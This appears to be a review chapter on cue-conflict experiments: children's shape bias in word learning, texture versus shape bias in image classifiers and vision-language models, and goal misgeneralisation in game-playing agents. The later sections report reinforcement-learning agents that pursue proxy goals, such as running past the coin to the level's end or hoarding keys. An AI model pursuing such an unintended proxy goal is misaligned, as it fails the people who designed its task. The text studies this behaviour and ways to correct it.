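
### When neither answer seems right

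Cimpian and Markman (2005), in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, go further and argue that the procedure produces much of the apparent preference for shape. They criticize a version of the task that uses pictures of familiar things. In one experiment, a child learned that a birthday cake was a "sud" and had to find another sud among a top hat, a pie and a present. The top hat is shaped like the cake, but a child who thinks that words name kinds won't want to call it a sud. Preschoolers also find broad categories like "dessert" difficult, so they may not see why the pie should qualify. When another researcher ran a similar task, 43% of the children were unwilling to choose anything, and many looked around the room for a better answer.

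Cimpian and Markman showed 24 children aged three to five a picture, then had them choose between one with the same shape and one from the same broad category. With simple shapes on a plain background, children chose the shape match 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They chose it 54% of the time for slightly more complex shapes, such as a bicycle, and 46% for objects in a natural scene, neither distinguishable from guessing. Cimpian and Markman then tested 24 more children with a third option, a blank sheet of paper that meant "it isn't here". These children chose the shape match between 25% and 39% of the time, depending on the pictures, which is about the third expected from guessing. In later experiments, children preferred an object of a different shape if it belonged to the same everyday category as the first.

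A forced choice can therefore make a cue look like the basis of a decision when it is only a last resort. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because each comparison between plain and natural backgrounds rests on two groups of 12. It also concerns familiar things, and children know much more about these than their shape. Kucker and colleagues note that children rely on shape more when a category is new to them, as it was in the experiments by Landau and her colleagues.

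### Holes, patches and textures

The word "shape" can cover more than one cue. In *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features*, Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe (2023) separated an object's outline from whether it had a hole. They showed 66 children, mostly between two and seven years old, a named cardboard cut-out and three others. One had the same outline but differed in whether it had a hole, another matched on the hole but had a different outline, and the third had a different outline with a bite out of its edge. Over 264 trials, the children chose the outline match 126 times, the hole match 102 times and the bitten shape 36 times. Outline therefore accounted for only 55% of the choices that matched either cue.

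The children might have seen each hole as a dark mark on the surface. To test this, Kenderla and colleagues replaced the holes with grey patches of the same size and shape and tested 21 other children. These children chose the object with the same outline in 68 of 84 trials and the one with matching patches in 10, so outline's share of the choices between the two rose to 87%. Children evidently treat holes as part of an object's structure and patches as decoration.

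When holes competed with colour, the result was again nearly a tie, with 113 choices for the match on holes and 117 for the match on colour. But about half of the children stuck to one cue on all four trials, compared with only about a quarter when holes competed with outline. An average near 50% can therefore come from children who waver or from two groups with opposite firm preferences, and distinguishing these cases requires looking at each child's choices.

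Children's choices also depend on how easily they can see differences in each feature. Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025), in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, tested 300 preschoolers with grey drawings of invented objects. The shapes and textures varied greatly between objects in one set of drawings and only slightly in the other. After seeing one named example, children chose shape over texture 89% of the time with the distinct drawings and 70% with the similar ones.

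Other children saw two examples with the same name, which had the same texture but different shapes. This is direct evidence that shape does not define the word, and with the distinct drawings texture choices rose from 11% to 68%. With the similar drawings they reached only 54%, no better than guessing. A second experiment, with 240 more children, always gave two such examples and varied the distinctness of shape and texture separately:

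| | Textures easy to tell apart | Textures hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes easy to tell apart | 71% chose texture | 26% chose texture |
| Shapes hard to tell apart | 73% chose texture | 49% chose texture |

In the top right cell, children chose the shape match three quarters of the time, even though the examples had just ruled shape out. They could see the textures, though. In a single-cue test, where the alternative matched in neither shape nor texture, another 60 children picked the texture match between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on their age and the drawings. Detecting a cue was not enough for children to choose it over a more distinct one, so a preference measured with one set of objects partly reflects how closely the experimenter matched the cues in distinctness.

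### Small changes of procedure

Kucker and colleagues collect cases in which even smaller choices by the experimenter changed the result. Suppose the dax is made of sponge. If the experimenter holds up one object at a time and asks "Is this a dax?", children tend to accept both an object of the same material and one of the same shape. If both objects are on the table and the child has to hand over the dax, the child usually picks the one of the same shape. The forced choice shows which cue is stronger, but not that the child would have accepted either object.

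The warm-up can also affect which feature children use. Children who begin by matching rubber ducks are more likely to choose by shape afterwards, while those who begin with balls of modelling dough are more likely to choose by material. 16-month-olds in a highchair handled the test materials more messily and chose by material more often than those at an ordinary table. Highchairs are where infants eat apple sauce and other foods whose names refer to substances, so the seat may act as a cue.

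Several of the researchers who wrote the review also developed the attention account, and they see this variation as further evidence that children learn which cues go together. But such an explanation can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. The training study gives it stronger support, because Smith and colleagues predicted, before they counted the words, which children would learn new names faster.

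## Do image classifiers rely on texture or shape?

A network trained on photographs of cats could learn to identify them by shape or by texture, because the pictures show both a cat's outline and its fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) separated these cues with pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, as a cat in this example, while the networks mostly classified them by texture, as an elephant. This became the best-known cue-conflict result in machine learning, and researchers still disagree about what it means.

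The CNNs in the title are convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results over many layers. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers have long used it to train and compare classifiers.

### How the test worked

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and clock. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an elephant, they could use a close-up of its skin, but a bottle has no distinctive surface, so they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They replaced any picture that at least one of four standard networks failed to recognise, so every picture had passed a single-cue test.

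A style-transfer program then merged the pictures in pairs. It altered an image until its layout, as measured inside a neural network, matched one picture and the statistics of its surface patterns matched the other. The researchers made five images for every combination of a shape category with a texture category, for a total of 1,280 (16 × 16 × 5). They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

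ImageNet's categories are narrower than the 16 in the test and include several breeds of cat, for example. The researchers used WordNet, a hierarchical database of words, to assign the narrow categories to the broad ones, and took the broad category that the network scored highest as its answer. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

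The score is the same shape bias as in the tests of children. With ns shape answers and nt texture answers,

shape bias = ns / (ns + nt).

People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on a version of ImageNet with each photograph rendered in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the category, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%.

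### Is the cause the data or the design?

The retrained network had the same design, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that much milder changes to the data could also shift this preference. They distorted the colours of some training pictures, blurred them and added visual noise. They also cropped pictures less tightly, since a small crop may show fur but no outline. When they used stronger distortions and longer training as well, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

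Changes to the network's design usually had smaller effects. Replacing convolution with attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of a picture against each other, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching convolutional network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 15%, 20% and 37%. A network trained without category labels also scored 37%, but this may be due to the heavy distortion of its training pictures rather than the lack of labels, because an ordinary labelled network trained with the same distortions scored 40%.

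Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside networks that classified images by texture. Using the conflict images, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a feature from a network's internal activity. From the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, the probes identified the shape category 66% of the time and the texture category 81% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. For AlexNet, an older network, the figures were 78% for shape and 66% for texture. In both networks, the probes identified shape less accurately from layers nearer the output. These networks therefore carried information about an image's shape even when they classified it by texture.

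Training a network on stylised pictures may not teach it to recognise objects by their overall shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The textures are identical, so a network can recognise both animals only from the arrangement. Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed scores on this test. Across 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so either one accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. A network can evidently get a high shape bias by using local contours, or by relying less on texture, without combining the parts of an object into a whole.

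### Problems with the pictures

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the original experiment. First, the texture images also contain shapes and colours. A picture of many chairs contains chair legs and chair backs, and some of these survive style transfer, along with the chairs' colours. A network that answers "chair" may therefore be responding to small shapes. Second, style transfer covers the whole image, including the background, so there is much more texture than shape for a network to detect. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

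Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already tested the second objection. They took the original conflict images and a standard ResNet-50, painted the background white, and in some versions also shrank the object. They did no retraining. Their published scores imply the following breakdown of the answers:

| Conflict images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
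|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66% |
| White background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89% |

A white background turned a strong preference for texture into a clear preference for shape. This doesn't prove that 66% is the network's true shape bias, because a white background also makes the outline stand out. The object's size matters too, because halving its width and height removes three quarters of its textured area but only half the length of its outline. Every conflict image contains some amount of each cue, and the score depends on those amounts. The courier robot's designers would have the same difficulty if the robot followed a large label over position but followed position over a small label.

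Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial pictures in which they controlled how many pixels showed each colour, shape and texture. The networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels, so their preference reversed when Wolff and Wolff swapped which features were large and which were small. When the areas were equal, the networks showed no general preference for any of the three. Geirhos and colleagues had removed texture from the background in another way, by filling a plain silhouette with a texture. Networks still favoured texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to details inside an object, such as a cat's eyes, which a silhouette leaves out and style transfer partly preserves.

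The pictures are also hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues point to a keyboard covered in elephant skin, where the keyboard is barely visible. They asked 88 people to name the shape in some pictures and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. For the original conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People who can't identify the texture will choose the shape whether or not they generally prefer shapes, so the human score of 96% may partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise.

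### Problems with the score

As Kim and colleagues point out, two networks can have the same shape bias even if one of them recognises hardly anything. The ratio can also rise when a network has learned nothing about shape. Hermann and colleagues tested a network that had learned to detect how far a picture had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32%, compared with 22% for a network trained on category labels. But it gave the shape answer for 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%. Most of the difference in shape bias came from texture answers, which the rotation network gave for 30% of the images and the other network for 48%. In the last row of the table above, shape bias was likewise highest at quarter size, even though the network named fewer shapes than at half size.

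Kim and colleagues give two more examples. The first is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes to a picture designed to fool it. By the old score, this training increased the preference for shape more than methods meant to increase it did. But they measured no increase in the network's ability to use either cue, and Doshi and colleagues likewise found that the training had no effect on performance with their rearranged pictures. The second is quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision, shape bias by the old score rose while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell.

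They also object to the restricted set of answers. Suppose a network thinks an image is most likely a rabbit, then a cat. If "rabbit" isn't on the list, the scorer records "cat", and the network gets credit for a shape it didn't really recognise. When they allowed all of ImageNet's categories, convolutional networks named the correct shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the correct texture in 21%. With the restricted set, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the correct answers rose from 16% to 40% purely because of how the scorer treats wrong answers. People also had only 16 options, though, so giving the networks hundreds more would have made the comparison unequal in another way.

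Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories are recognisable by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Human agreement was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures when every ImageNet category was available as an answer.

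The new score is based on where the correct category falls in the network's ranking of all possible answers. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

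These two figures measure slightly different things. REFINED-BIAS presents each cue separately, in as pure a form as possible, so its "preference" compares how well a network can use each cue alone, not which cue the network follows when both are present. The result also depends on the choice of categories. The researchers deliberately picked categories that both people and networks could recognise, and a harder set of shapes would have pushed the figure above 0.49. The separate sensitivities are more informative than the ratio because they can show that a network has become better or worse at using both cues.

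### What happens when a cue is removed?

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as ears and wheels. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people classified the same pictures, this time by clicking on written names or on an extra button for pictures that weren't clear.

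The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Reducing texture lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly more than disrupting overall shape did, but breaking up small, local shapes lowered it severely. Modern training methods nearly halved this last loss without changing the network's design. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people's results. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, and suggest that the original experiment had detected this. Their conclusion is specific to everyday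 photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

Jiang and colleagues object that the shuffle may simply have been more destructive than the filter. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, taken with nearly identical settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet and mixes bits of background into the object.

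Measures like these can mislead too. Jiang and colleagues moved a picture five pixels to the side, and its shape scores fell sharply although anyone could still see what it was. They therefore measured damage by how well the categories remain separate. Using a fixed set of hand-designed image features, they calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a change is

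1 − J(changed pictures) / J(original pictures).

If J falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests they relied more on texture.

This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking but doesn't settle the question. Blurring also weakens edges, and the blurred pictures kept only 57% of their original score on one measure of shape, so some of the loss may come from damaged shape. The hand-designed features may also miss information that a network uses. And Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffle with warping, so they did not repeat the test that produced the fall to 28%.

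### Why preference and reliance can differ

Suppose a simple network adds up the evidence for each category and picks the highest total. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape adds 2 points to "cat", the fur adds 1, and background clutter adds 1.5 to a wrong category. The network correctly answers "cat", by 3 to 1.5. If we remove the fur, it is still right, by 2 to 1.5, but if we remove the shape instead, it is wrong, by 1 to 1.5. Now a style-transfer program covers the whole picture in elephant skin, which adds 3 points to "elephant". The cat's shape still adds only 2 to "cat", so the network answers "elephant". The removal test correctly shows that the network relies on shape, and the cue-conflict test correctly shows that it prefers texture when there is this much of it.

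The example works only because texture was stronger in the conflict image than in the photograph. If each cue always added the same number of points, removing the cue that won conflicts would lower the score at least as much as removing the other. So when the two kinds of test disagree about a network, there are three obvious things to check. The conflict images may exaggerate one cue, as Wolff and Wolff's white backgrounds suggest. The removal may have destroyed too much, as Jiang and colleagues argue. Or the network may combine its cues in a more complicated way than addition.

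Hermann and colleagues and Wolff and Wolff both replicated the original observation, finding a shape bias close to 22% when they gave the original images to a standard ResNet-50. But this result is about those images, and it does not establish that such a network recognises ordinary photographs mainly by texture. The evidence on that question conflicts, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers remove each cue. The probes showed that convolutional networks can represent shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that texture bias is not inherent in convolutional networks, which is consistent with the original paper, since it attributed the bias to the training data.

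The evidence that a higher shape bias is useful is weaker. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on stylised and ordinary pictures together made a ResNet-50 more resistant to most kinds of image corruption. Burgert and colleagues note that later work suggests stylised training may have this benefit whether or not it increases shape bias.

### Can a prompt change the preference?

A vision-language model joins a language model to a vision encoder, a network that converts a picture into a form the language model can process. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflict images to many such models and asked which of 16 options best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above the standard ResNet-50 and well below people. The version of CLIP that many of these models used as their encoder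 scored about 60% by itself, so much of the difference from ResNet-50 was already present in the encoder.

Training with language may favour shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that ordinary vision encoders mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict images, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. Vision-language models still seem to need texture, however. *BareBones* (2026) tests them on shapes with no colour or texture and calls the result a "Texture Bias Cliff".

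Gavrikov and colleagues then tried to change the preference through prompts. They asked some models to identify the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for prompts that worked better. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, the most effective prompts lowered shape bias to 49% or raised it to 72%, with little effect on the share of answers that matched either cue. Moving models towards texture was generally easier than moving them further towards shape. The search used the same images as the final test, so these prompts might work less well on new ones. Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of people to ignore shape and report texture, but the group's shape bias was still about 70%.

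Whether a prompt works depends heavily on the cue. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested more recent models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts. One set of images placed two objects side by side, and another printed one object's name across a picture of a different object. With a neutral question, Qwen3.5-9B chose the pictured object over the printed word 88% of the time. When the prompt directed it to the word, it chose the word 98.5% of the time. Prompts about left and right, or top and bottom, worked almost perfectly in all four models they examined closely.

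Other prompts had much less effect. One conflict combined the coarse layout of one picture with the fine detail of another, which somewhat resembles a conflict between shape and texture. People followed the coarse layout 80% of the time, while no model did so more than 61% without special instructions. The best prompts raised the four models' rates to between 57% and 68%. Prompts also did little to make models follow a chosen colour channel.

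Linear probes suggest that some cues respond poorly to prompts because little information about them reaches the language model. Probe accuracy on the models' internal activity was 96% to 99% for the cues that responded well to prompts, but at most 72% for coarse layout and fine detail and 49% for the colour channels. The researchers could still change the preference that had resisted prompts by training a few extra inputs to the vision encoder and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the two models where they tried this, the choice of coarse layout rose to about 99%, and the choice of fine detail rose to 87% in one model and 99% in the other.

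Showing the models examples almost never changed which cue they followed. Before each question, the researchers gave a model five conflict images with answers that all followed one cue. Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom object about 95% of the time after examples that favoured the bottom, and just as often after examples that favoured the top. The models sometimes failed to notice the pattern, but when the examples all followed the printed word, they correctly described that rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations and still chose the word in only 3% to 35% of the tests.

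## Do game-playing agents seek an object or a place?

An agent in a video game makes hundreds of moves, which show both where it goes and how well it gets there, so researchers can run a cue-conflict test on its goal. Langosco and colleagues chose games in which the reward always came with some other feature, such as a position on the screen. They trained agents until they played well, then separated the reward from that feature and watched where the agents went. Each agent was a neural network that saw only the screen image. It usually practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

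### The coin at the end of the level

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun, a platform game in the style of *Sonic*. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a single coin, which is the only source of reward. The coin always lies at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ends the level. At least three candidate objectives therefore earn full reward in training, and it takes two different tests to separate them:

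| Candidate objective | Prediction if the coin is elsewhere | Prediction if the character can walk through the end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | Goes to the end | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Passes through and keeps going |

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that had lost its skill would have died or got stuck. Retraining the agent with other random seeds gave the same result. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reports the same behavior in an agent published by another team. Jacob Hilton, a member of that team, commented that the two teams had used slightly different versions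 of the game, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed for this agent. He still agreed that the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the end of the level.

Moving the coin can't distinguish an agent that seeks the end wall from one that just moves right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels in which the character could walk through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This favours "move right", but the evidence is less direct than it looks because the level always ended beside the wall in training, so the agent never needed to learn to stay there.

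### One agent, two proxies

The agent's network had an actor output, which chose the moves, and a critic output, which estimated how much reward was still to come. During training, the actor learns to favour moves that turn out better than the critic's estimate, but the agent does not use that estimate when it chooses a move. The actor's moves can therefore differ from those the critic's estimates would favour, even though in these agents both outputs shared the layers that processed the picture.

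To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the levels with the walk-through wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going. The critic had learned to value being next to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

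Ordinary levels can't expose this disagreement between the actor and the critic. Moving right takes the character towards the wall, where the critic's value estimate is highest, and the wall then stops it. An actor that always moves right therefore acts consistently with the critic's estimates until someone makes the wall passable. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour in that test. The actor could also go wrong when the critic is right, since it can learn a proxy for a correct estimate too.

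### Does the agent ignore the coin?

An agent that runs from one end of a level to the other will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To interpret its misses, we need to know how often it would miss the coin if it could not see it. Suppose this baseline rate is 70 misses out of 100. An agent that misses 70 is then behaving as if the coin were not there, while one that misses 55 is responding to it, even though it still misses more than half the time.

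Langosco and colleagues calculated this baseline by measuring how often the agent would have run into an invisible coin. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of a level missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one. The agents usually followed position when the cues conflicted, but the coin seems to have had some influence, so it is too strong to say that they ignored it. The size of that influence is uncertain, partly because the researchers counted a miss only if the agent went on to reach the end. If an oddly placed coin sometimes led the agent to get stuck or die, that would also have lowered the count.

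They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the misses, and higher percentages reduced them further. One reader of the 2021 write-up estimated from its graph that 2% had cut the failures to a third, but also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the right-hand fifth of each training level. Their agent then went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where it had never found one.

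### Cheese in the corner

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, so the agent might have learned to reach either the cheese or the corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still went to the corner.

The maze is better evidence of a preference for a place than the coin game. The walls are different in every maze, so the mouse can't reach the corner by always moving in the same direction. It has to find a new route each time.

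To make position a less reliable guide, the researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going straight to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. A fifth of a level was enough for Shah's CoinRun agent, but it may not be enough in another game.

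### Keys and chests

Keys and Chests is also a maze game. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. In the test, an agent whose objective is to open chests should collect only the keys it needs, while one whose objective is to collect keys should pick up all of them, even though half are useless.

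The agent routinely collected every key before it opened the remaining chests. It also occasionally spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader suggested that the objective was instead to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. That would explain most of what the agent did, but not its attempts to collect the displayed keys.

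Here the proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the intended objective of opening chests, whereas the corner was just where the cheese was. The conflict is also milder than in CoinRun. The training method discounted rewards by only 0.1% per step, so a chest opened 100 steps late was still worth about 90% of its full reward. An agent that runs past the only coin in a level forfeits the whole reward, while one that collects spare keys may lose little if it still has time to open the chests.

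Longer training games can prevent a similar mistake. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Agents trained in 25-step games kept collecting shields in longer games after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step games switched almost entirely to apples.

### Wrong goal or lost skill?

An agent can also fail a conflict test because it no longer knows how to play. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the contrast of the picture that the agent sees. To distinguish this kind of failure from the pursuit of a wrong goal, they use the grid calculation described earlier, which compares an "agent" pursuing some goal R with a "device" following some fixed rule d. The probability of a path, τ, under each explanation is

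p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R), summed over all the possible goals, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d), summed over all the possible rules.

Here p(R) and p(d) are prior probabilities, set before seeing the path. By their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over the paths the policy produces.

The grid had 20 × 20 squares, and each accessible square was a possible goal. A device chose its next move only from what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. Both explanations allowed for some random moves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

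| Path | Agent | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| Goes to the usual place, but the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Knows one route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

For the path to the goal's old location, the difference of about 16 makes the agent explanation millions of times more probable than the device explanation. But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with simple programs and did not do the calculation for the agents that played CoinRun or the maze games. They acknowledge that prior probabilities are difficult to choose, that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments, and that some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category.

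The definition also requires a "low" reward without setting a threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests judging harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the CoinRun agent that misses the coin does no better than no agent, since both earn nothing. The key collector does better than no agent as long as it opens some chests, even if it pursues the wrong goal.

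Researchers can also look for goals without listing every possible fixed rule, by checking whether an agent's choices are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, then tested them in mazes containing 276 different pairs of objects. They recorded which object each agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for every object, then predicted that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object in each remaining pair. About 90% of these predictions were right. Random wandering would not produce such consistent choices, and training had not required them.

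### Training on levels that separate the goals

More informative feedback can correct a proxy goal only if the agent encounters situations where pursuing the proxy is wrong. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, paused a maze agent's training two thirds of the way through and ran it in mazes with cheese in random places. The language model GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of the agent's paths and chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to finish training the agent in mazes where the cheese was still confined to a region near the corner. This helped at seven of the region sizes they tried. It did not help when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, because every path to the cheese was then also a path to the corner, so rewarding the agent for reaching one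 could not discourage it from going to the other.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching for distinguishing levels, where the agent can lose reward by pursuing the proxy. In the corner maze, most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing. Their method uses regret, the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. Ordinary training reduces the average regret over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent practises on those.

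If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of the training levels, ordinary training may not correct a mouse that always goes to the corner, just as it may not correct a courier robot that always goes left. The adversary would choose only levels from that 1%, where the mouse's regret is high, so the mouse would have to learn to find the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. If an agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. The proof assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, that it can choose any level the agent will meet later, and that the reward is correct in every level it can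 choose.

Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well. Every agent scores zero in a maze with the cheese walled off, so an adversary that minimizes scores would keep choosing such mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in these mazes is also zero, because no agent could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not favor them.

To test the method, they rebuilt the corner maze and Keys and Chests on 13 × 13 grids, along with a third game in which cheese usually sat on a dish. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the mouse in the corner maze did not learn to seek the cheese until the share reached about 10%. With smaller shares, it still did well when the cheese was in the corner, so its failure was not just a loss of skill. When the cheese was elsewhere, it often went to the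 corner, although it had never been rewarded for reaching the corner itself. All the regret-based methods they tried succeeded with a share of 1%, and some with less.

The 10% needed here is much more than the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun, so no standard share of unusual levels makes ordinary training safe.

The most successful adversary made small changes to levels it had already found useful and calculated the exact best possible score in each level. Agents trained with it learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. When there are no distinguishing levels, an adversary has none to select unless its changes can create them. When the changes could move the cheese, the method could succeed even from a share of zero.

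In most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the adversary has to estimate it. The researchers also tried using the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level. This worked well in the corner maze but badly in Keys and Chests, where the level-changing adversary did worse than ordinary training. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, the estimate treats one chest as the best possible result, so the regret appears to be zero and the adversary discards a level the agent needs. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a new estimate that better identifies challenging levels. But correcting a proxy also requires levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and a very challenging maze can still have the cheese in the corner.

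## Do maze agents seek a colour or a shape?

The cheese-in-the-corner test checked whether an agent sought an object or a location. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent sought a colour or a shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, so location was no guide. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape, both in random places.

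The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the gem. In runs where it didn't have to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had generalised by colour. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines rather than yellow things, but the training reward is the same for both goals.

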